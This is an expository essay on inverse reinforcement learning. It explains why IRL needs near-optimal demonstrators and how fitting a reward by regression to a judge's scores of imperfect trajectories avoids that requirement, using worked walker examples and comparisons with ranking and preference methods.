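# Learning a reward function from an expert's scores of suboptimal behaviour

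## Why inverse reinforcement learning needs a near-optimal demonstrator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by collecting rewards. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but did not believe they could put numbers on these trade-offs.

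In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an expert performs a task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. In learning from scores, anyone or anything can attempt the task, well or badly, and the expert gives each attempt a number. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) describes this as changing the expert's role from demonstrator to judge. The case for this change is that IRL needs a near-optimal demonstrator.

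### States, returns and features

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent is in a state s_t, such as a square on a map, and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A policy π gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each available action.

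The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(τ) = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … = Σ γᵗ r(s_t)

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Most of the classic work assumes that the reward is linear in known features of the state. If φ(s) is a list of k feature values (is this square road, is it mud) and w is a list of k weights, then

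r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Abbeel and Ng consider this fairly unrestrictive when the feature set is rich, since in the extreme case every state and action can have a feature of its own. Linearity also has a useful consequence. The weights come out of the sum, so the return of a trajectory is w·ψ(τ), where ψ(τ) = Σ γᵗ φ(s_t) is the trajectory's accrued features. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives its feature expectations,

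μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t) | π]

and its expected return is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

The rest of the argument uses a small example in which a walker can reach a goal by two routes of six steps each. The clean route crosses 6 road squares, and the muddy route crosses 4 road squares and 2 mud squares. The true reward weights are 2 per road square and −3 per mud square, and the discount factor γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The clean route then returns 6 × 2 = 12, and the muddy route returns 4 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 2. A clumsy demonstrator takes the muddy route despite strongly preferring the clean one.

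### Where the assumption enters

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The mathematics relies on the behaviour being optimal. Suppose the learner has the demonstrator's whole policy, and the actions are numbered so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, P_a the matrix under some other action a, and R the list of rewards for all states.

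1. The value of each state, meaning the expected return from there onwards, satisfies V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.
2. If the demonstrator is optimal, no other action leads on average to better next states, so P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. The immediate reward drops out of the comparison because it depends only on the current state.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives (P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

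Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the second step from the general condition for an optimal policy, and Parr's *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024) presents the third as a set of linear constraints on R. The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal enters at the second step. Without it, there is no reason to believe the inequality, and the later steps are unsupported.

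The walker's fork involves one choice and so one inequality. Let a and b be the unknown rewards for road and mud. If the muddy route is optimal, then 4a + 2b ≥ 6a, which simplifies to b ≥ a, so the reward for mud must be at least as high as the reward for road. The true weights, 2 for road and −3 for mud, violate this constraint. The clumsy demonstration therefore rules out the correct reward function, which is worse than giving the learner no information.

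Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward, and their proofs don't require the expert to be optimal. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. When the margin falls below a tolerance ε, some mixture of the policies has feature expectations μ within ε of the expert's. Because expected return is w·μ and the size of the true weights w is bounded by 1, that mixture earns a true return within ε of the expert's. Matching a good expert is a strong result, but the guarantee is close to worthless when the expert performs badly, because it allows the mixture to perform just as badly.

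The clumsy demonstrator takes the muddy route and accrues features of (4, 2), four for road and two for mud. Suppose the algorithm starts from the clean route, with features (6, 0). The first weights point along the difference, (−2, 2), so they penalise road and reward mud equally. The optimal policy for those weights takes the muddy route and matches the demonstrator exactly. Its true return is 2, while the clean route's is 12. If the demonstrator took the muddy route on only half the trips, the average features would be (5, 1), and the matching policy would also take it half the time, for an expected return of 7.

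The same thing happens with a human demonstrator in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator's feature expectation for collisions was 0.1167. The learned policy's was 0.1332, and the weight on collisions came out positive. That counts as a success, because the driver meant to hit the cars. In the middle-lane style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, so collisions were a by-product. The learned policy reproduced them almost as often (0.0542 against 0.0600), and the weight on collisions was again positive, though tiny. Abbeel and Ng offer no guarantee about individual weights, so its sign is weak evidence. But the algorithm has no input that would separate what a driver wants from what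 a driver merely lets happen.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to handle behaviour that is "noisy and imperfect". In place of a demonstrator who always takes the best trajectory, they assume one who takes better trajectories more often:

P(τ) = exp(w·ψ(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This is the form for tasks without chance in the transitions.) They then choose the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. At that maximum the model's expected features equal the demonstrator's, so the result carries the same parity guarantee as Abbeel and Ng's.

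This relaxes the assumption, but by less than it may seem. Under the walker's true weights the two returns differ by 10, so the model gives the muddy route a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 1 in 22,000. If the demonstrator takes that route on 8 trips out of 10, the best fit has 2(b − a) = ln 4, which puts mud about 0.69 above road. If the demonstrator takes it on 2 trips out of 10, the fit puts road about 0.69 above mud, which is the right order, but the true gap is 5. If every trip is muddy, the fit keeps improving as b − a grows, and no finite answer is best. The demonstrator may therefore make mistakes, but they must be rarer than the successes for the weights to come out in the right order, and rarer by an exponential factor for the sizes to be right. Parr puts this assumption on a slide and asks whether it is reasonable.

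Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the later and now more popular version of the method treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. This matters for modelling people, who often deviate from the best course in complex tasks. The assumption is reasonable for slips, but not for a walker who has never heard of the clean route and so makes the same mistake every time.

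Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, tested ignorance of this kind. They note that fitting by likelihood tends to give higher reward to whatever demonstrators visit often, whether or not it is good. One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent, and 20 demonstrators who each knew about a different portal and navigated as if the rest did not exist. Together they knew every portal, but 19 of the 20 ignored any given one. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. For maximum-entropy IRL the shortfall was 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all twenty. Their own method, which needs a declared bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality, reduced it to 0.043. A second experiment trained a language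 model on arithmetic problems, with five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools and produced dummy calls for the others. The reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL ranked the optimal answer above a slightly flawed one 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant reward.

### Many rewards fit even a perfect demonstration

If the walker is flawless and takes the clean route, the constraint becomes 6a ≥ 4a + 2b, or a ≥ b. The true weights satisfy it, but so do a = 1, b = 0 and a = b = 5. The last pair gives a constant reward, under which both routes are equally good and every behaviour is optimal. Parr, Ziebart and colleagues, and Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* all point out that all-zero weights fit any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

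Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and Gleave and Toyer list scale among the differences that a learner may ignore. Other differences change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. For example, weights of −1 for road and −1.5 for mud also fit the clean demonstration. Suppose the walker is then on a new map and must choose between 8 squares of road and a short cut with 2 squares of road and 2 of mud. Under the fitted weights, the short cut returns −5 and the long way −8, so the learner takes the short cut. Under the true weights, the long way is better, because it returns 16 and the short cut returns −2.

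IRL methods need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from its rivals by the widest margin, which is sensible only when the demonstrator is good. For the clumsy walker, the gap to maximise is 2(b − a). With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the rule assigns 1 to mud and −1 to road, which is as wrong as those limits allow.

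More data of the right kind can resolve ambiguity about the reward, but it cannot correct for bad demonstrations. Cao and colleagues proved that, for demonstrators with some randomness in their choices, watching the same person act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on this line of work in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm that picks which environments to request demonstrations in. If the expert is optimal up to a known degree of randomness, the error of the learned reward across those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of requests. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the bound gains a second term that is proportional to the expert's own suboptimality and does not shrink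 with n. They write, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." This is a mild case because the expert still behaves optimally for some reward close to the true one, whereas a demonstrator who lacks the skill for the task may not.

### Why good demonstrations are hard to come by

These problems matter less for tasks where near-optimal demonstrations are easy to get. Gleave and Toyer consider IRL well suited to things that people do easily but would struggle to specify, such as walking and driving. Good demonstrations are harder to get for tasks that people do badly. Burchfiel and colleagues mention athletic performance and food preparation, where many people can recognise a good result but few can produce one. Villin and colleagues observe that each demonstration in robotics requires a skilled human operator, and Kim and colleagues add that the operators who supply the data vary in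 proficiency.

In the other common situation, the data already exist and nobody chose the demonstrators. Arora and Doshi count the use of recorded data among the attractions of IRL, and give the example of learning to merge onto a motorway from an archive of ordinary traffic. They also say that IRL methods mostly assume the observed agent follows an optimal policy, which is doubtful for ordinary drivers. Ziebart and colleagues also used recorded data. They had over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. On held-out test trips, their model's most likely routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. These figures measure agreement with the drivers. That is the right measure for predicting where a taxi will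 turn next, because the model should capture a driver's bad habits too, but it doesn't show whether the routes were good.

Recorded attempts of mixed quality are much easier to find than an expert who performs well, and for many tasks a person who can tell the good attempts from the bad is also easier to find. Burchfiel and colleagues therefore use linear regression to fit reward weights to such a person's scores. Their method still relies on near-optimality, but it is the person scoring the trajectories who must be near-optimal, rather than whoever produced them.

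## From scores to a reward, step by step

Learning from scores grew out of research on telephone dialogue systems. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) studied an automated service that booked technicians for people with faulty landlines. At each of eight points in a call, the system chose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic style of speech. No expert could demonstrate the right choices, because nobody knew which style worked best at each point. But callers could judge how well a call had gone, and their questionnaires provided an overall score between −1 and 1 for each of 740 calls. El Asri and colleagues looked for the reward function whose returns came closest to those scores, and called the method distance minimisation.

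A year later, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin trained policies on rewards learned this way (*Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, 2013). Burchfiel and colleagues cite that paper as the source of the method, which they call distance minimisation IRL (DM-IRL). El Asri, Geist and colleagues renamed it SBIRL (*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Both names refer to the same regression, and the two papers from 2016 mainly add theory about how scoring errors affect the learned policy.

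### The procedure

1. Collect trajectories. Any policy can produce them, good or bad, and old logs will do as long as they record the states visited.
2. Compute each trajectory's accrued features, ψ(τ), and make them one row of a matrix M.
3. Ask the judge for one score per trajectory, and put the scores in a list ṽ.
4. Find the reward weights ŵ for which the predictions Mŵ come closest to ṽ.
5. Treat ŵ·φ(s) as the reward for state s, and use any reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that maximises it.

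The judge scores whole trajectories without saying which steps were good. With a linear reward, however, the return w·ψ(τ) and the reward w·φ(s) share the same weights, so estimating the weights by regression on the trajectory scores also gives a reward for every state. The information about individual steps comes from comparing trajectories. If two walks differ only in the amount of mud they cross, the difference between their scores must be due to mud.

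Least squares chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared gaps, Σ (w·ψ(τᵢ) − ṽᵢ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives the equations MᵀMw = Mᵀṽ, and hence

ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀṽ

The inverse exists only if the trajectories differ enough in their features. Otherwise the fit needs an extra rule, such as a penalty on large weights. For deterministic domains, Burchfiel and colleagues suggest a fit that minimises the largest gap instead. They use least squares in their experiments because it is faster and less sensitive to outliers.

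### A worked example

In the earlier walker example, the true weights are 2 for road and −3 for mud, with no discounting (γ = 1). The judge watches three walks, none of them very good, and scores the first walk 0.5 points too high and the third 0.5 points too low.

| Walk | Road squares | Mud squares | True return | Score given | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.33 |
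| B | 1 | 3 | −7 | −7 | −7.26 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.02 |

Let a and b again be the unknown rewards for road and mud. If the scores were exact, two walks would be enough, because 4a + b = 5 and a + 3b = −7 have the single solution a = 2, b = −3. With the scores actually given, no values of a and b fit all three walks. Solving for walks A and B alone gives a ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ −3.05. These values predict a score of −1.82 for walk C, but the judge gave it −2.5. Least squares instead finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors across all three walks.

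The entries of MᵀM are

- 4² + 1² + 2² = 21
- 4×1 + 1×3 + 2×2 = 11
- 1² + 3² + 2² = 14

and the entries of Mᵀṽ are

- 4×5.5 + 1×(−7) + 2×(−2.5) = 10
- 1×5.5 + 3×(−7) + 2×(−2.5) = −20.5

so the equations to solve are

21a + 11b = 10
11a + 14b = −20.5

The determinant is 21×14 − 11² = 173, which gives

a = (14×10 + 11×20.5) / 173 = 365.5 / 173 ≈ 2.11
b = (−11×10 − 21×20.5) / 173 = −540.5 / 173 ≈ −3.12

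The squared gaps for these weights add up to about 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the true weights. These weights match the scores more closely than the true weights do because they are fitted partly to the judge's errors.

The fitted reward gives the clean route (6 road squares) a return of 12.7 and the muddy route (4 road, 2 mud) a return of 2.2. The true returns are 12 and 2. The learner now ranks the clean route higher, although none of the scored walks followed it. On the map with the short cut, the fitted reward gives 16.9 for the 8 squares of road and −2.0 for the short cut. This ranking is also correct, unlike the one produced by weights of −1 and −1.5, which were consistent with a flawless demonstration.

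Scores also remove much of the ambiguity in IRL. All-zero weights are consistent with any demonstration, but here they predict a score of 0 for every walk and miss the judge's scores by 5.5, 7 and 2.5. Doubling the weights doesn't change any decision, so a demonstration can't rule it out, but it doubles every predicted score, which can be checked against the judge's scores. Burchfiel and colleagues therefore describe the aim as recovering the expert's actual reward function, whereas most IRL methods look for one that explains the expert's behaviour.

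### The assumption that replaces optimality

For any of this to work, the scores have to be sums of rewards. In 2016 El Asri and colleagues wrote the assumption as follows: there are true weights w* such that every trajectory's score satisfies

ṽ = w*·ψ(τ) + η

where the noise η is zero on average. In other words, the judge has a hidden reward for each state, and the score approximates the discounted sum of those rewards.

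Burchfiel and colleagues defend this assumption as the natural counterpart of one IRL already makes, since IRL also fails if the expert demonstrator is not maximising a sum of rewards. That is fair, but scoring requires more of the expert in one respect. A demonstrator only has to act on a preference, while a judge has to report the total on a numerical scale, and the choice of scale affects the learned rewards. Suppose the judge dislikes negative marks and adds 10 to every true return, giving 15, 3 and 8. The order of the walks and the gaps between them are unchanged, but least squares now gives 3.85 for road and −0.17 for mud, so mud looks almost harmless. An easy fix in this case is to add a constant 1 to every row of M, which lets the regression learn the offset. It then recovers 2 for road, −3 for mud and 10 for the offset exactly.

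Missing features are harder to repair. In the 2012 study, El Asri and colleagues fitted the reward to 540 calls and tested it on the other 200. The predicted returns differed from the callers' scores by 0.29 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, partly because the system had no record of whether it had done what the caller wanted. Some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned, regarded the call as a failure and scored it badly. These calls ended in the same recorded state as the successful ones, so the fitted reward gave that state a compromise value, which overrated the failures and underrated the successes. The first version of the state space also had no state for a caller hanging up, and the fit was consistently wrong on those calls until El Asri and colleagues added one.

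When El Asri and colleagues replaced the callers' scores with a formula based on task completion, time-outs, speech recognition failures and the number of turns, the average error was 0.07. This is not directly comparable with the error for the callers' scores, because the formula uses a different scale. Still, they attribute the easier fit to the state space, which already contained the features that determined the formula's score.

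### Why the score can't be paid out at the end

A reward function has to give each state one number, and many different trajectories end in the same state. Skipping the regression and giving the agent the score as a reward when it reaches the final state would therefore lose the differences between those trajectories' scores. The walker's two routes both end at the goal, with returns of 12 and 2. If the goal's reward is the average, 7, both routes return 7 and the walker has no reason to avoid mud. Any other reward for the goal would also make the two returns equal.

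Discounting causes another mismatch. In 2016 El Asri and colleagues pointed out that trajectories of different lengths can end in the same state with similar scores. With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 10 is worth 5.9 at the start of a five-step trajectory and 3.5 at the start of a ten-step one, even if the judge liked both equally.

An algorithm that learns from recorded trajectories can work around this by giving each trajectory its own score as a reward at the end, scaled up to cancel the discount. The reward is then no longer a function of the state, but it can still train a policy. El Asri and colleagues used this method as a baseline in 2013, on a system that gives restaurant information after asking for a location, price range and type of food. They simulated 600 dialogues, scored them with a formula, trained a policy on each kind of reward and tested it on 200 new dialogues. The average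 score was 0.007 when the reward came at the end and 0.062 with per-step rewards from distance minimisation. With 2,300 training dialogues, the averages were 0.04 and 0.08.

They concluded that spreading the reward over the dialogue leads to better policies. The results support this conclusion at both sizes, but each average has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10, so the experiment does not show that distance minimisation beats the baseline. Another of their methods, which derives per-step rewards from the estimated value of each state, did better, at 0.13 ± 0.09, but its interval also overlaps the baseline's.

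### How much a single total leaves out

A judge could instead cut each trajectory into pieces and score every piece. Most of the theory on whether this would help is about agents that choose their own trajectories as they learn. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) analysed an agent that sees only the total reward of each attempt and estimates the per-step rewards by regularised least squares. They bounded the agent's regret, which is its shortfall against the optimal policy, summed over all its attempts. The bounds grow with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero.

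Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, compared different numbers of segments by dividing attempts of H steps into m equal segments and giving the agent a noisy total for each. With d features, K attempts and known dynamics, the best achievable regret is of order d√(HK), up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on m, so scoring more segments barely helps.

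If the judge instead gives only a yes or no for each segment, with the probability of a yes depending on the segment's total reward, regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If H·r_max is 10, this factor is about 148 for a single verdict on the whole attempt (m = 1) and about 2.7 for five verdicts on its parts (m = 5). Liu and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable.

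*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) similarly concludes, for training language models to reason, that if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from the outcome alone is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. A polynomial factor can still mean much more data for long trajectories, and an archive of old attempts may not have the coverage. But for numerical scores, these results give little reason to have the judge score each step.

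### Per-step rewards or predicted totals

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) also had a human score a robot's attempts at a task, but they never computed a reward for individual states. They summarised each attempt by a few outcome features, which could be the smallest distance to a goal or the energy used, and fitted a flexible regression model to predict the score from these features. The robot then adjusted its controller's parameters to raise the predicted score.

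If the predictor is linear in the accrued features, this choice makes no difference to the regression, which also gives the per-step reward. A per-step reward is useful because standard planning algorithms need a reward at each step. A reward on states also applies to trajectories of any length, and to environments where the same actions have different effects. El Asri and colleagues (2016) give two reasons for learning a reward: it can transfer to other environments, and the agent can keep improving by reinforcement learning after the reward is fixed. A predictor of totals can also transfer, but only to a task where the same summary of a whole attempt still makes sense. For example, Daniel and colleagues learned a reward for grasping a box and reused it to teach the robot to grasp a pestle.

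Per-step rewards require the judge's standard to add up over steps. Suppose a judge scores the robot by how close it came to the goal at its nearest point. Daniel and colleagues' model can represent this standard directly, but a sum of state rewards can't unless the state records the closest approach so far, because a smallest distance is not a sum over steps.

Linear regression has also been used to divide a total score among its parts in the training of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to individual steps, describes a method called RED. It takes an existing reward model, a neural network that scores a whole response, and fits a linear regression on the network's internal activations to estimate how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the score. According to the survey, training on these token-level rewards works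 better than spreading the credit evenly. RED uses the scorer's internal activations, which a human judge can't provide.

### Requirements compared with ordinary IRL

Burchfiel and colleagues compare the two approaches point by point. In the terms used here, their comparison is as follows.

| | Ordinary IRL | Learning from scores |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's job | Perform the task | Score attempts at the task |
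| Who must be near-optimal | The demonstrator | The judge |
| Whose dynamics the method needs | The demonstrator's and the learner's | The learner's |
| Planning problems to solve | Some to find the reward, then one for the policy | One, after finding the reward |
| What the learned reward should match | The expert's behaviour | The expert's own reward |

IRL needs the demonstrator's dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities, because it has to work out what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently. When a person demonstrates for a robot, these probabilities describe a human body and may be hard to estimate. Regression on scores uses only the states that occurred. Efroni and colleagues note that their estimator likewise uses the observed visits to each state rather than the expected ones, so not knowing the dynamics does not distort the estimated reward. The learner's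 own dynamics still matter when it looks for a policy, but it can discover them by trial and error.

The difference in how much planning the methods need was clearer in 2016 than it is now. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes a new optimal policy every time it updates the weights. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRL methods still typically alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, but it also lists several that shorten the loop or avoid a separate planning stage. The paper's own method has no loop. It trains a model to imitate the expert's actions, uses that model to infer how valuable each action must be, and then calculates the rewards from those values. On simulated mazes and robot manipulation tasks, it was mostly two to three times as fast as the fastest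 alternative. The derivation still requires an expert who is optimal apart from a specified kind of randomness, so the method doesn't make poor demonstrations usable.

One of Kim and colleagues' guarantees doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, only a set of demonstrators varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. But if the declared bound on a demonstrator's suboptimality is too strict, it can exclude the true reward. Setting these bounds means judging quality, with one number per demonstrator instead of one per trajectory.

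## Choosing between demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Scoring takes a judge's time, and if the demonstrations are good enough, an IRL algorithm can learn from them without scores. The quality required depends on the task, and El Asri and colleagues measured it in 2016 for one family of artificial tasks.

### How good demonstrations must be to match scores

The experiment used 50 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and five actions per state. Every state had a random reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ was 0.9, so returns lay between 0 and 10. The learner had one feature per state and therefore 100 weights to estimate. A simulated judge scored each trajectory by taking its true return, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and rounding to a whole number.

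The demonstrators ranged from perfect to random, each choosing actions at random in some fraction of the states and acting optimally in the rest. El Asri and colleagues compared regression on the scores with two IRL methods that received the same trajectories without scores. One was Projection, a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The other was SCIRL, which Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012). SCIRL trains a classifier to pick the expert's action in each state and uses the classifier's weights as reward weights. For each learned reward, El Asri and colleagues computed the optimal policy and measured how far it fell short under the true reward.

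The table gives the share of states in which the demonstrator had to act optimally for each IRL method to do as well as scoring.

| Trajectories | Projection | SCIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 60% | about 40% |
| 500 | about 80% | about 55% |

As the amount of data grows, the demonstrator has to be better for demonstrations to match scores, because extra scores average out the judge's noise while extra demonstrations repeat the demonstrator's flaws. 500 trajectories give only five scores per unknown weight, so I expect scoring to outperform demonstrations with fewer trajectories on a task with only a handful of features.

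The percentages themselves won't carry over to other tasks. The simulated judge was ideal for regression, since its scores really were returns plus noise. The demonstrators also suited IRL fairly well. Their mistakes were random, so even in a bad state they took the best action at least one time in five, and no particular mistake dominated. A demonstrator with a fixed bad habit, like the clumsy walker, would probably have to act correctly in more states than the table suggests.

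### Keeping imperfect demonstrations

Several methods keep the flawed demonstrations and ask for something cheaper than a score for each one.

Kim and colleagues need only the declared bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality. They keep every reward function under which each demonstrator's shortfall is within that bound. In the walker example, with unknown rewards a for road and b for mud, the muddy route falls short of the clean one by 6a − (4a + 2b) = 2(a − b). A declared bound of 10 therefore means a − b is at most 5. The true weights, 2 and −3, differ by exactly 5, so they are kept. Ordinary IRL amounts to declaring a bound of 0, which excluded them.

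Many wrong rewards survive too, including a constant reward and any reward that prefers mud. Kim and colleagues choose among the survivors by picking the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of some baseline policy that they assume is much worse. Suppose the baseline walker crosses 2 road squares and 4 mud squares. The clumsy walker's lead is (4a + 2b) − (2a + 4b) = 2(a − b), so the rule picks the largest gap allowed, which is 5 and happens to be correct. With a declared bound of 20 it would pick a gap of 10, and with a bound of 4 a gap of 2. The baseline supplies the order of road and mud, and the declared bound supplies the size of the difference. (This leaves out their normalisation, which makes all rewards non-negative and fixes their sum at 1.)

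The remaining rewards are provably close to correct under either of two conditions. Both conditions require that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward.

- Some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound.
- For every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator who is already about as suboptimal as the bound allows, and who would look worse still under the wrong reward. That reward then breaks the bound.

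The second condition does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, but its bounds must be nearly exact because a loose bound, though safe, rules out very little.

The earlier experiment with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew a different one, tested the second condition. In a companion experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all. The shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty. Maximum-entropy IRL fits a single reward to everyone's pooled behaviour, so its shortfall fell only from 0.594 to 0.330, even though the twentieth demonstrator was perfect. In the arithmetic task for language models, Kim and colleagues' reward ranked the optimal answer above a slightly flawed one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

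The grid experiments used the same bound, 0.1, for every demonstrator, so the method can tolerate somewhat crude bounds. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But this requires another way to tell good performance from bad, which the judge was supposed to provide.

Ranking demonstrations requires less of a judge than scoring them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes an earlier method, T-REX, which fits a reward function that reproduces a ranking of demonstrations by quality. On simulated robots and Atari games, policies trained on these rewards consistently outperformed the demonstrators. But ranking still takes work, and it is hard when demonstrations are similar in quality. The paper's own method,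 D-REX, needs no judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and assumes that noisier versions are worse. This can produce any number of ranked trajectories. A feature is probably bad if it becomes more common as the noise increases, and probably good if it becomes rarer.

D-REX needs no judge, but it assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that noise makes the copy worse. Both assumptions are false for the clumsy walker, because the copy always takes the muddy route and gets a return of 2, while a walker who picks a route at random gets 7 on average. D-REX would rank the muddy route first and learn a reward that favours mud. Like maximum-entropy IRL, it suits a demonstrator who knows roughly what to do but does it badly.

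Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the learned policy must beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from optimal has to exceed

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where ε_Φ is the largest gap between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the optimal one, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 already contributes 2 to the right-hand side. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, as one would expect, since a bad demonstrator is easy to beat. It gives no assurance that the learned policy is good.

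Kim and colleagues construct problems in which the demonstrators are good enough for the paper's method to come arbitrarily close to the true reward, but rewards learned from rankings stay wrong by a constant amount. They also point out that a strict ranking doesn't exist when two demonstrators are equally good at different things.

Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, ask the expert to summarise the whole collection of demonstrations. The summary, called an optimality profile, is a histogram of how often the demonstrators were in states of high, middling or low value, where the value can include later rewards. The learner looks for a reward function that produces the same histogram. A profile alone is not enough, because different reward functions can produce the same one. If the walkers spent half their time on road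 and half on mud, a profile with half its mass at 2 and half at −3 would fit equally well if the rewards for road and mud were swapped. Haug and colleagues therefore added between 10 and 50 ordered pairs of trajectories, and usually fewer than 10 trajectories with known returns.

They tested this on a simulated lunar lander. From the trajectories of 100 poor to mediocre policies, the agent learned to hover over the landing site without landing. When they added three trajectories from a near-optimal policy, it learned to land and slightly outperformed the best demonstration. With only 20 or 50 ordered pairs, the learned reward was much worse without the profile, so the profile reduced the number of comparisons needed. But they computed the profiles from the true returns and left open how to get one from a human expert. I suspect most people would find it easier to score the trajectories than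 to draw the histogram.

### The information in a score and in a comparison

A ranking is a set of comparisons, and comparisons are the main alternative to scores. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge prefers the trajectory with the higher return, but not always:

P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)) / σ))

Here σ sets how noisy the judge is. The learner chooses the reward weights that make the judge's choices most probable. As with scores, judgements of whole trajectories yield a reward for each state. Preference-based methods can now learn a reward, although El Asri and colleagues objected in 2016 that they learned only a policy.

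Suppose a judge with no noise compares walks A, B and C from the earlier example, whose true returns are 5, −7 and −2. The judge puts A first, then C, then B. The true weights, 2 for road and −3 for mud, reproduce this order, but so do weights of 2 for road and 1 for mud, which give returns of 9, 5 and 6. A learner with the second set of weights would treat mud as rewarding, and would choose 5 squares of road and 1 of mud (true return 7) over 4 squares of road (true return 8). More comparisons could expose the error, but scores for the same three walks are enough, because the second set of weights gives B a return of 5 and the judge scored it at −7.

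A noisy judge reveals more about the size of the difference between two returns than a noiseless one, because a noisy judge makes more mistakes when the difference is small. This only helps when the returns are fairly close, so comparisons are a poor way to measure large differences. If σ is 1 and the gap is 12, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.999994, which in practice can't be distinguished from the probability for a gap of 20.

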